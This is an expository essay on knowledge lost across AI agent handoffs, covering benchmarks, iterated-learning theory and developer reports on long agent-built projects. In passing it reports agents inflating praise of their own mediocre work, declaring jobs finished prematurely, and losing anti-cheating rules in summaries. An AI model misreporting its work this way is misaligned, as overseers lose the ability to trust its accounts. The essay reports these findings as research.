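A subagent depends on the instructions the main agent writes for it. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measures a small part of what these instructions leave out. In this benchmark, a main agent interviews a simulated business user, designs software and delegates the coding to a subagent.

The main agent knows that attached files arrive in a field called "file_data", and the finished program must use exactly that name. Srivastava and colleagues can therefore search the instructions and the code for it. A missing reason is harder to check for, because people can word the same reason in many ways.

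In one case, a main agent had a subagent write code for a program to review contracts. The main agent mentioned attached files but didn't name the field that held their contents. The subagent guessed, and wrote code that looked for "content", "data" or "b64". The finished program never read the contract it was supposed to review.

A failure like this can have three causes, which the researchers count separately:

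- In a handoff loss, the main agent had the detail but left it out of its instructions.
- In an elicitation gap, the main agent never obtained the detail, usually because it didn't ask the user.
- In an implementation error, the subagent received the detail and still got it wrong.

Of 54 failures involving field names, 29 were handoff losses, 19 were elicitation gaps and six were implementation errors. The handoff losses affected 9.9% of the 292 programs. They were most common in the contract review task, where programs with a handoff loss averaged 0.18 out of 1 and the others averaged 0.44.

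Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 lost no field names in 18 programs each. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost them in four, and the weakest model in eight. Stronger models may therefore rarely lose field names. The count doesn't show whether they keep reasons and warnings as reliably, since the main agent may treat those as irrelevant to the coding.

Separating the causes helps because each needs a different remedy. If a subagent reintroduces parallel retries, the team should check whether anyone recorded the ordering fault, whether the main agent knew of it and didn't pass it on, or whether the subagent read the warning and ignored it. A better memory would help only in the first case. For handoff losses, Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the subagent the original specification as a file, so that it no longer depends on a paraphrase. A main agent could likewise pass on the retry module's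 decision record instead of paraphrasing it.

### What each handoff would keep of the retry module

The table uses the earlier example of the agent that stopped after shortening the wait to six seconds. In this version, the agent had read the supplier's new terms during the session and saved nothing in a design log.

| Kind of owner knowledge | Files only | Notes or a summary | Full trace | Why |
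|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the module does | Survives, but the successor can't tell that the change is untested | Survives, and good notes say that the tests have not run | Survives | The edits are in the repository, but the state of the work is not |
| Why it does so | Lost, except for the number six | Survives if the writer includes the supplier's limit, but exact figures are easily dropped | Survives, because the agent read the terms | The reason came from outside the code |
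| What people tried and rejected | Lost | Uncertain, because a failed idea can look irrelevant once the agent has moved on | Survives, with the output of the failed run | The agent deleted the only code that showed the attempt |
| When to reopen a decision | Lost | Survives only if the writer thinks to state it | The facts survive, but the successor has to work out the condition | Finishing the task doesn't require anyone to state the condition |
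| How to judge a new request | Mostly lost | Partly survives, for requests the writer foresaw | The evidence survives, but the successor has to see that it applies | Nobody knows the request when the handoff takes place |

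## What is lost over a long chain of handoffs?

An agent that owns a module for years goes through hundreds of handoffs, and most agents build each new summary on the previous one. Tirmazi and colleagues list Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Goose and Cursor as examples. A detail missing from one summary can't return in the next unless the agent comes across it again.

A chain of instances can also fail to learn something that no single instance knew. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this by comparing one agent that kept its whole history with a chain of agents that each left a short note for the next.

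### Small worlds with hidden rules

Liu built 56 small worlds, each a text program whose rules the agent has to work out. In one of them, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one further move first. If the agent makes three moves without completing the operation correctly, the attempt ends. The agent wins by completing the operation four times. It sees only that the lamps change and that attempts end.

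Liu calls each attempt a life and scores it from 0 to 5 by how far the agent gets. Every life has a new layout and new starting values, so a memorised sequence of moves is useless and only the rules carry over.

The rules of each world fit in a note of 300 characters, or about 50 words. These worlds are therefore an exception to Naur's argument that nobody can write down everything an owner knows. A reference model reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with this note and in 0.6% without it, so a low score shows that an agent lacks knowledge rather than skill. Liu also split the rules into 323 facts so that another model could check which facts an agent's note contained.

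Six conditions differ in what passes from one life to the next:

| Condition | Who plays | What a new life starts with | What the writer of a note can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | One agent, one life | Nothing | There is no writer |
| Oracle | One agent, one life | The designer's note of the rules | There is no writer |
| Relay | Eight agents, one life each | A 300-character note | The previous note and the writer's own life |
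| Compaction relay | Eight agents, one life each | A 300-character note | The same, plus the records of all earlier lives |
| Record relay | Eight agents, one life each | The records of all earlier lives | There is no writer |
| Memory | One agent, eight lives | Everything it has seen and said | There is no writer |

A record contains the screens and actions from a life, but not the agent's reasoning. Relay is closest to how most agents hand over now.

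### How much did the chains lose?

All six models learned less in a chain than alone. In the table, the Relay and Memory scores are averages over lives five to eight. The share lost is the fraction of Memory's gain over Solo that the chain did not achieve.

| Model | Solo | Relay | Memory | Oracle | Share lost | Life in which a lone agent reached the chain's final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
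| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% | 3.0 |

For four of the six models, a chain of eight agents got about as far as one agent did in four lives. The chains learned more slowly but were still improving at the end. Eight lives are too few to show whether they would catch up.

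The loss depended on how long a world took to learn. GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 0.03 marks in worlds it could solve alone within two lives. It lost 0.62 marks in worlds that took three or four lives, and 1.01 in worlds that took longer or that it never solved. The weaker models lost less than the strongest ones in some of the hardest worlds, because they had learned little to pass on. A more capable owner would therefore still lose knowledge, but about harder problems.

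### Where does the loss come from?

Liu splits the loss into three parts. Let M, F, C and R be the average scores under Memory, Record relay, Compaction relay and Relay. Then:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

These are the parts for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten worlds where it lost most, with M = 4.24, F = 4.29, C = 3.47 and R = 1.65:

- **Change of agent:** M − F = −0.05. Both conditions provide all the evidence, but only under Memory did the same agent live through it.
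- **One compression:** F − C = 0.82. The next agent gets 300 characters instead of the full record.
- **Repeated compression:** C − R = 1.82. The note is equally short in both conditions, but under Relay its writer can't go back to the evidence.

The total is 2.59 marks, and repeated compression accounts for 70% of it. Liu ran the same comparison for two other models, each on its own ten worst worlds:

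| Model | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression | Total loss | Share due to repeated compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 | 40% |

Liu chose these worlds because Relay had done so badly in them compared with Memory. Some of those bad scores were probably bad luck, which would exaggerate the share of the loss due to repeated compression. Across all 56 worlds, where this selection problem doesn't arise, writing the notes from the full record still recovered 61% of the marks that GPT-6.1 Sol lost (0.39 of 0.64).

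Dave and Goedecke disagree about whether doing the work gives an agent anything that a record of the work can't. In these worlds, an agent that had played every life had no clear advantage over fresh agents, and with GPT-6 Astra the fresh agents did slightly better. The measurement is rough, though, and for GPT-6.1 Sol the true difference could be about half a mark in either direction.

### Do longer or better organised notes help?

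Liu also changed the length of the note and the instructions to its writer. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's scores on its ten worst worlds (a dash marks a combination without a reported score):

| Instructions to the writer | 300 characters | 600 characters | 1,500 characters | 3,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a note for the next player | 1.65 | 2.48 | 3.83 | 3.65 |
| Revise the note you inherited | 1.98 | – | – | – |
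| List what is confirmed, ruled out and still open | 1.57 | 1.95 | – | – |
| Mark what you verified and record what you can't explain | – | – | 3.49 | – |
| Write a note, with the full record to read | 3.47 | – | 3.47 | – |

The more elaborate instructions helped little, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix handoffs with a better template. The ledger of confirmed, excluded and open points even did slightly worse than a plain note of the same length.

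Longer notes helped a lot. For all three models, an ordinary note of 1,500 characters did about as well as a 300-character note written from the full record. Liu suggests that a longer note has room for raw observations as well as conclusions. A real agent can leave far more than 1,500 characters, so it may lose less than these chains did. But a module's history is far longer than eight short games, and notes of any practical length will omit most of it.

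### A fault that takes three incidents to see

Liu's explanation is that a note contains what its writer has already worked out. If a rule takes several lives to discover, the early evidence for it looks like unimportant detail, so the writer leaves it out. A later agent then can't combine that evidence with its own.

The retry module could have such a fault. Suppose the supplier ignores an order number that it has already received, but clears its list of numbers at midnight. An order gets through just before midnight, and the confirmation goes missing. The module retries six seconds later, after midnight, and the supplier ships the goods twice. This happens three times in a year, to three different instances:

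| Incident | Network outage | Large order | First attempt | Retry | What the instance writes down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Yes | Yes | 23:59:57 | 00:00:03 | "An outage caused a duplicate shipment" |
| July | No | Yes | 23:59:55 | 00:00:01 | "Large orders can ship twice, even without an outage" |
| November | Yes | No | 23:59:58 | 00:00:04 | "Outages can also duplicate small orders" |

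After the March alarm, the cause could be the outage, the size of the order or the time. If all three alarms have a single cause, the July alarm rules out the outage and the November alarm rules out the size, which leaves the time. A human owner woken at midnight all three times would probably notice the pattern. The July instance has only the March note, which doesn't mention the time because the outage seemed to be enough of an explanation. By November, the notes contain two plausible guesses but don't record when the earlier alarms went off.

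A heading for open questions wouldn't have helped either, because the March instance didn't think it had one.

The notes in Liu's chains fit this account. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note also had it right 89% of the time. When a fact was missing, the next note supplied it only 14% of the time, so the chains were much better at keeping conclusions than at reaching new ones.

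Access to the record improved the notes. On 12 worlds, including the ten worst, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly recorded 24% of the facts in its later notes under Relay and 47% under Compaction relay. The designer's notes fit all the facts in the same space, so even with all the evidence, the model failed to pass on about half of them correctly.

### What does the theory of iterated learning predict?

Psychologists call this kind of chain iterated learning. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) models a chain in which each learner sees only the previous learner's examples. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives each explanation before seeing any evidence. It updates the prior by Bayes' rule, picks an explanation at random according to the updated probabilities, and uses it to produce examples for the next learner.

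Griffiths and Kalish proved that after enough handoffs, the chance that a learner holds a given explanation equals the prior probability of that explanation, regardless of what the first learner saw.

Suppose there are only two explanations. An instance that inherits the midnight explanation passes on the outage explanation 30% of the time, and an instance that inherits the outage explanation passes on the midnight explanation 10% of the time. The long-run chance of finding the midnight explanation is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. Each handoff multiplies the gap between the current chance and 25% by 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6. Even if the first instance is certain of the midnight explanation, the chance of finding it falls to 26% after eight handoffs.

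People drift in the same way. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites an experiment by Kalish and colleagues in which each person learned how two quantities were related from the previous person's answers. Within four generations, the answers had settled on a rising straight line, whatever relationship the chain had started with.

An owner is better off than these learners because the module keeps supplying new evidence. With new evidence arriving, how much a chain learns depends on what each learner passes on. *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet* (Beppu and Griffiths, 2009) found that observing other learners' behaviour is not enough for knowledge to accumulate, but communicating how plausible each explanation is can be. In the ideal case, each learner passes on its probability for every possible explanation, and the chain learns as much as one learner who has seen all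 the evidence.

Real notes usually contain only a conclusion. In *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony*, Whalen, Maurits and colleagues (2014) studied chains of people who passed on conclusions without reasons. The 927 participants had to judge which of eight blocks belonged to a category. Each person saw two, four or six of the blocks being tested and received the previous person's complete answer, but not the reasons for it. When people saw only a few blocks being tested, the chains improved at first and then levelled off. Whalen and colleagues conclude that a chain like this may never fully learn a difficult category.

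Asking agents to state probabilities would only partly solve the problem, because the learners in these models start with every possible explanation in mind and an agent may not. The March instance might write "80% the outage, 20% the size of the order", but that note would preserve no evidence about midnight, which the instance never considered as an explanation.

The theory also suggests why longer notes helped so much. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2025) simulated chains in which each learner made one observation and passed on its beliefs through a limited channel. When the channel carried less than about seven bits, later learners did worse than the first. With slightly more, they usually improved and then levelled off. Above about ten bits, they did nearly as well as with perfect communication. These thresholds depend on the task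 and can't be converted into characters, but GPT-6.1 Sol's scores followed a similar pattern, rising a lot as notes grew to 1,500 characters and not rising beyond that.

### Why did chains of people do better?

Liu based the experiment on *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021), which found no such loss in people. The 80 participants formed ten chains of eight. Each participant played ten unfamiliar video games with two lives per game, then edited the message they had inherited and passed it on. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average person who played alone with unlimited lives, and used about as many lives.

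This doesn't show that people hand over knowledge better than models do, because the experiments differ in several ways:

- Tessler's players all started from the same first level, so a message could include a route. Liu's agents faced a new layout every time.
- The players had two lives before they had to write, and many of the games were easy to understand quickly.
- By the eighth generation, the typical message had six sentences, which might not fit in 300 characters.
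- The people who played alone came from a separate study. As Tessler and colleagues acknowledge, having unlimited lives may have changed how they explored the games.

Letting each writer edit the inherited message helped GPT-6.1 Sol only a little, so it is probably not the main reason for the difference. The study includes no human players, though Liu notes that people could play the same 56 worlds, which would allow a direct comparison.

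The human chains also recovered well from bad luck. Sometimes a player failed the first level after the previous player had beaten the whole game, but the previous player's good message often survived, and the next player could master the game again. An agent could similarly protect its module's notes by not rewriting them after a session in which it learned little.

Artificial learners can improve over a chain of handoffs. In *Language and Experience* (2025), simulated learners playing ten games passed messages down through ten generations. They improved in every game that the first generation hadn't already mastered, although progress was less steady where the rules were hard to put into words.

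### Should a team keep the raw record?

Liu recommends saving the complete history in storage, where it takes up no room in the context window, and showing it to the agent that writes each new summary. In the retry module, the November instance would then have the logs from March and July and could compare the times.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found independent evidence for this. They took 19 abstract puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory and had it write lessons from the correct solutions. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. When it updated them after each puzzle, its success rate fell to about 53% after ten rounds. Newer models also got worse with time. GPT-5.5 managed its own memory over a longer series of puzzles, and its accuracy rose from 78% without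 memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. In several other tests, keeping the old attempts worked about as well as writing lessons from them.

Saving the full record is not enough if the agent doesn't read it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long, realistic jobs such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs. One method saved the full history to a file before each compaction and gave the file's location in the summary. It did no better than an ordinary summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

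Two differences probably explain the contrast with Liu's result. Liu showed the writer the record, while the agents in these jobs had to decide to open the file. The jobs also left most of the agent's progress on disk, whereas in Liu's worlds only the note or the record outlasts a life. When Salle and colleagues looked at information held only in the context, they did find a growing loss. The program-building task had three rules against cheating, and on average the summary lacked one of them after the first compaction and two after the tenth.

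A software module is somewhere between the two, because its code and tests preserve much of what earlier instances learned, but not the reasons or the unexplained incidents. Liu doesn't claim that the size of the loss carries over to software. The worlds are synthetic, their rules never change and the notes are very short. Liu is the study's only author and hasn't published the code, so other researchers can't yet rerun it. Liu claims that the parts of the loss rank in the same order for every model tested, but for GPT-5.6 Terra, one compression caused slightly more loss than repeated compression.

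The recommendation is also harder to follow for a real module. Eight short games fit in a context window, but if a working session produces 100,000 tokens, ten sessions would fill a million-token window. After a few weeks, the writer of a summary would have to search the record instead of reading all of it. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that raw histories can't grow forever.

Searching the old logs would be enough to find the midnight fault. All three incidents involved duplicate shipments, so the November instance could search for those and compare the three sets of times. Finding the fault would be much harder if it had caused a duplicate shipment in March, a missing invoice in July and a wrong stock count in November, because the instance would have no reason to look for the three together.

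## What do long projects built with agents show?

Most experiments with notes and handoffs cover a few tasks or a few short games, and none has lasted as long as people own modules. A few developers have kept agents working on one system for weeks or months and written about it. Their reports have no control groups, but the agents had memory files, design documents, search, tests and a person to ask, all at the same time.

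### The Codified Context project

*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) is the most detailed report. Vasilopoulos, whose background is mainly in chemistry, built a multiplayer game that has to keep players on different computers synchronized. Claude Code wrote all 108,000 lines of its C# code in 283 sessions over 70 days of part-time work.

For the first ten days, the agents had only a memory file of about 100 lines. As the game grew, Vasilopoulos added to it until there were three layers:

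- A "constitution" of about 660 lines, which every session loads. It contains the project's rules, its known failures and a table of which specialist to call when changing certain files.
- 19 specialists. Each is a specification of 115 to 1,233 lines, which a fresh instance loads when it takes on work in one area, such as networking or the camera.
- 34 documents, each about one subsystem, which agents find through a keyword search.

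Together these documents total about 26,200 lines, or 24 for every 100 lines of code. At 10 tokens per line, the code would slightly exceed a million-token window, while the documents would fill about a quarter of it.

Vasilopoulos planned few of the specialists in advance. When a long debugging session made no progress, he found it quicker to create a specialist for that area and restart the task.

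### A specialist whose memory resets

The networking specialist is the closest case to a module owner that forgets everything between sessions. The project's logs contain 85 calls to it, each of which started a fresh instance from a specification that grew to 915 lines. About 65% of the specification is knowledge of this particular game, including the theory of how the players' computers stay synchronised and tables that match symptoms from past debugging sessions with their causes and fixes. Vasilopoulos created the specialist because synchronisation bugs kept recurring and he had to explain the whole theory again each time.

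Its hardest case involved random numbers. Each player's computer works out combat results separately, using a function that always gives the same "random" number for the same inputs. If one input differs between two computers, the players see different results, even though each result looks correct on its own. This began after a change to how the game kept time, which affected 12 files.

The debugging session filled the context window five times and included 84 edits. Vasilopoulos studied the logs to narrow down the problem and called the specialist at key points. The specialist found three faults that five earlier attempts had missed: a check that silently failed under normal conditions, two clocks that ran at different rates, and a sign error in the correction between them. It also advised against using time as an input, because small differences between the clocks would always risk different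 results. Replacing the time with a count of shots fired fixed the bug.

An owner does much the same when reopening an old design decision. Vasilopoulos credits the specification, which explained how sensitive the function was to timing. But he had already narrowed the search, and he didn't give the same clues to an instance without the specification, so a fresh look at the narrowed problem might have been enough without it.

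It is also unclear how well the project recorded the lesson. In a shortened version of the document on random numbers, the function takes the shot count as an input, not the time. But the same document still lists "same time" as a requirement and recommends using the synchronised clock to fix one kind of disagreement. That may be left over from the old design, or the combat code may need the clock for something else. The shortened version doesn't explain why the project dropped time as an input, so an instance that read only this version could put it back.

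### The save system and the shop

The game saves permanent data, such as a player's gold, to disk and keeps temporary data in memory while the player moves between levels. If an agent writes to the wrong place, a temporary bonus can become permanent or gold can disappear after a restart. A 283-line document explains this arrangement. Agents consulted the document in 74 sessions over four weeks, during which they built five features that affected saving. They followed the arrangement each time, and Vasilopoulos reports no bugs in the save system.

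This is a good record for a rule that is easy to break. But much of the document describes what the code does, which a careful agent might have worked out by reading the code. Most of the 74 sessions also can't have involved building one of the five features, so there were far fewer than 74 chances to make the mistake.

The shop is a better example of knowledge about failed designs. Its first version sent every message by a fast method that sometimes loses messages, so a closed shop could stay on a player's screen. Sending everything reliably fixed that but used too much bandwidth, because the game sends the cursor's position 60 times a second. After several more attempts, the agents recorded the lessons in a 126-line document with a procedure for choosing between the two methods. They got the next feature of this kind, a selection dial, right on the first attempt. This is only one feature,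 but the document did contain the results of failed attempts, which the finished code wouldn't show.

An empty search result was also useful. When an agent searched for a document on the items that defeated enemies drop and found none, Vasilopoulos realised that nobody had documented that subsystem. The agent then read about ten source files and wrote the missing document before changing any code.

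### Upkeep and two outdated documents

Updating a document took about five minutes in any session that affected it. Vasilopoulos also reviewed all the documents regularly, which took 30 to 45 minutes each time. Upkeep took one or two hours a week in total.

That wasn't always enough. On at least two occasions, outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one case, the combat document still named the old fields for a character's statistics, so an agent calculated damage using a method the project had abandoned. The code looked correct, and the mistake was found only in testing. Vasilopoulos found the cause of each error in the same session it occurred.

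He has since published a program that compares recent commits with the documents and warns the agent when code has changed but its document hasn't. It would catch the outdated statistics but, like any check on commits, would miss a change in the supplier's rate limit.

### Accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic

Staff at the two companies have described projects that were larger or ran with less supervision. Lopopolo (2026), in an OpenAI post also called *Harness engineering*, describes a product for which Codex wrote all the code. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, left 16 agents to work on a compiler. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, used agents to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Two Anthropic posts, *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) and *Harness design for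 long-running application development* (2026), describe shorter attempts to build whole applications.

| Project | Duration | Size | What carried knowledge between sessions | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's product (Lopopolo) | Five months | About a million lines, 1,500 pull requests | A short AGENTS.md, design documents, and plans with decision logs | Priorities, acceptance criteria and checks of the results, from three engineers at first and later seven |
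| C compiler (Carlini) | Two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions | 100,000 lines | READMEs, progress files, notes on failed approaches, and git | The goal, the tests and the agents' roles |
| Port of Bun (Sumner) | 11 days | 535,496 lines of Zig to translate | The old code, a translation guide and a table of memory rules | The plan, a large existing set of tests, and close monitoring |
| Copy of the claude.ai website (Anthropic, 2025) | Not stated | More than 200 listed features | A feature list, a progress file and git | A short request and the agents' instructions |
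| Game-making application (Anthropic, 2026) | Several hours | 16 planned features | A specification, files passed between agents, and compaction | A one-sentence request, and repeated tuning of the agent that checked the work |

### OpenAI's product

Lopopolo's team began with one large AGENTS.md, which failed. It took up space the agent needed for the task, and it went out of date so quickly that agents couldn't tell which rules still applied. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of documents. Automatic checks look for missing links and outdated pages, and an agent regularly searches for documents that no longer match the code.

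Some knowledge still never reached the agents. A design decision that the engineers made in a chat thread was as unknown to an agent as to someone hired three months later. The team therefore kept moving such decisions into the repository.

When a written rule wasn't enough, the team turned it into an automatic check on the code, with an error message that explained the fix. The retry module could have a similar check that rejects code that sends failed orders in parallel, with a message that mentions the overtaken cancellations. The agent would then see the warning without having to search for it. But a check catches only the forms of a mistake that its writer foresaw, so code that split the orders between two servers might pass.

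The agents also copied whatever patterns they found in the code, including poor ones. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until they wrote down their principles and had agents make most of the corrections. Lopopolo says the team doesn't know how well the design of a system written entirely by agents will hold together over years.

### The compiler

Each of Carlini's sessions began in a fresh workspace with no memory, and the agent spent a lot of time finding its way around. Agents claimed tasks by writing small files, so that no two would do the same work. When an agent was stuck on a bug, it often kept a list of failed approaches that later agents could read.

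Carlini's compiler could compile the Linux kernel, but towards the end new features and fixes frequently broke old ones. Carlini added tests that blocked such changes and tried hard to remove the remaining limitations, but only partly succeeded. Naur's compiler also deteriorated as later programmers added to it. Carlini's may have done so because design knowledge was lost, or simply because of the limits of Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have replaced. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises a review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who was generally impressed. He thinks design and stewardship matter more when AI automates the writing of code.

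### The port of Bun

Sumner started Bun in 2021 and wrote the first version alone. Before the port to Rust, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Bun's usual patterns, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide. Agents then worked out when each piece of memory should be released and recorded the answers in a table for other instances. Up to 64 instances worked at once, and the existing tests ran more than a million checks on the result.

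Porting a program requires its owner to remember unusually little. The old code defines the correct behaviour, so an agent can translate a 30-second wait without knowing the reason for it. Sumner also chose a close translation so that his team could still maintain the program. He writes that anyone who understood the old code understands the new code. In Naur's terms, the people who already had the theory of the program kept it.

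The port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One came from a temporary value that was still in the code after the merge. Bun stores long file names in blocks, which had 2,048 places each in the old code but only 64 in the new code. A comment said that 64 was a stand-in until a later phase supplied the proper value, but no instance came back to check it. The change cut the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and some real projects hit it.

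Agents also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it. That rule suits a port, but in the retry module it could remove the explanation an owner needs for the 30-second wait, which looks odd but has a good reason.

### Work left half done

Agents building a copy of claude.ai often tried to do too much at once and filled their context window in the middle of a feature. The next instance had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, an instance would see how much already worked and declare the job finished too early. Anthropic addressed these problems by listing every feature at the start, marking them all as failing, and having each session work on a small part and leave an update.

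The list preserves the goal, which is useful when the work has a known end. A module owner has no such list because most of the requests haven't arrived yet.

Forgetting was sometimes an advantage. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is mediocre, and that it was easier to make a separate agent sceptical than the one that did the work. Sumner's reviewing agents saw only the change, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. They found serious memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible. An owner that remembered why the design seemed sensible might have missed them.

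### Who remembered?

At least one person was involved in each of these projects from beginning to end. Vasilopoulos wrote 2,801 prompts, about ten per session. More than 80% had 100 words or fewer, which he takes as a sign that the documents saved him from explaining things. But a short prompt can still supply the decisive fact, such as "The supplier has raised its limit."

People also noticed patterns across sessions. One of Vasilopoulos's rules is "If you explained it twice, write it down", but an instance that starts afresh can't know it has heard an explanation before. Carlini saw that new features had begun to break old ones, and the engineers at OpenAI saw poor patterns spreading. Software could do some of this noticing, for example by searching old conversations for repeated explanations. OpenAI's cleaning agents already look for code that departs from the team's principles, although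 people chose those principles.

The developer's memory is limited too. A developer writing on slhck.info (2026) calls context the limiting factor "both for the model and for me". Vasilopoulos expects experienced programmers to value his documents mainly for keeping a system consistent when it is too large for one person to hold in mind. *Harness Engineering - first thoughts*, a comment published on Martin Fowler's website about OpenAI's account, describes the harness as an attempt to make developers' experience explicit, which "can only go so far". It recommends directing people's attention to where it matters most instead of trying to do without that attention.

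Nobody has measured how much the people in these projects remembered for the agents. A researcher could make a first estimate from Vasilopoulos's logs by counting the prompts that supplied a reason or warning missing from the documents at the time.

### How much can these reports prove?

These projects show that agents can keep adding to a large system over hundreds of sessions, at least for some months, when they have documents, tests and people to help. Which of these was necessary is still unknown. Nobody rebuilt the same system without the documents, and in controlled tests memory files have made little difference to success. Vasilopoulos claims no causal effect and points out that his own skill grew during the project.

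These accounts probably overrepresent successful projects. Developers are less likely to write up a project they abandoned after three weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell the agents their staff describe. Sumner discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and that he used an Anthropic model before its release. However, the accounts also report failures that an advertisement would leave out.

The larger problem is that the projects were short. The longest lasted five months, far less than the average time that the Microsoft developers surveyed by LaToza and colleagues had spent on their code. In a new project, most decisions are recent, the people who made them are still there, and few of the outside facts have changed. An agent can do well under those conditions without needing to know why somebody rejected a design two years ago.

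### What would a fair trial need?

Vasilopoulos's next priority is to test agents with and without each layer of his documents. That would measure what the documents contribute. To test ownership itself, researchers could extend the comparison between one lasting human owner and a succession of instances to four groups, all with the same module and requests:

- one person who stays for the whole trial
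- a succession of agent instances that keep their own records and have nobody to ask
- the same kind of succession, with a person who stays throughout and answers questions
- agent instances that have only the current code, its tests and its commit history

Comparing agents that can ask a person with agents that can't would show how much the agents rely on that person's memory. Whoever writes the requests mustn't include what the agent is supposed to remember. "Make retries faster" is a fair request, but "make retries faster without letting cancellations overtake orders" includes a warning that the module's owner should remember.

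The trial must also last long enough for reasons to matter. Researchers could compress years of handoffs between agents into a much shorter period. Carlini's agents got through nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks for just under $20,000, or about $10 each. A simulated supplier could change its limit without notice, and a new model could replace the old one halfway through. The human owner can't experience three years of requests in two weeks, so that part of the trial would have to run at normal speed.

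The examiners need questions with answers that they can verify but that can't be found in the code alone. A complete log of the agents' work would let them write such questions. Anthropic's Managed Agents stores a log like this outside the context window, and the harness can go back to the events just before any chosen moment. The agents shouldn't see the questions while they are writing their notes.

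Some requests should repeat a rejected idea in a new form, and others should challenge a decision whose reason no longer holds. Without the second kind, an agent could score well by refusing everything that resembles an old mistake. As in a test of a model trained on the module, a few questions should be about events that never happened.

A trial that used ordinary requests would take a very long time. Suppose good records reduce bad decisions from 4% of requests to 2%. Researchers would need about 1,140 requests per owner to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, which is nearly four years' work at 300 requests a year. If they instead chose requests that conflict with old decisions, and records reduced failures on those from 50% to 25%, they would need fewer than 60 per owner. Both estimates assume that the requests are independent, but one bad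 note can spoil many later answers, so the researchers would need to repeat the trial with several separate successions of agents and preferably several modules.
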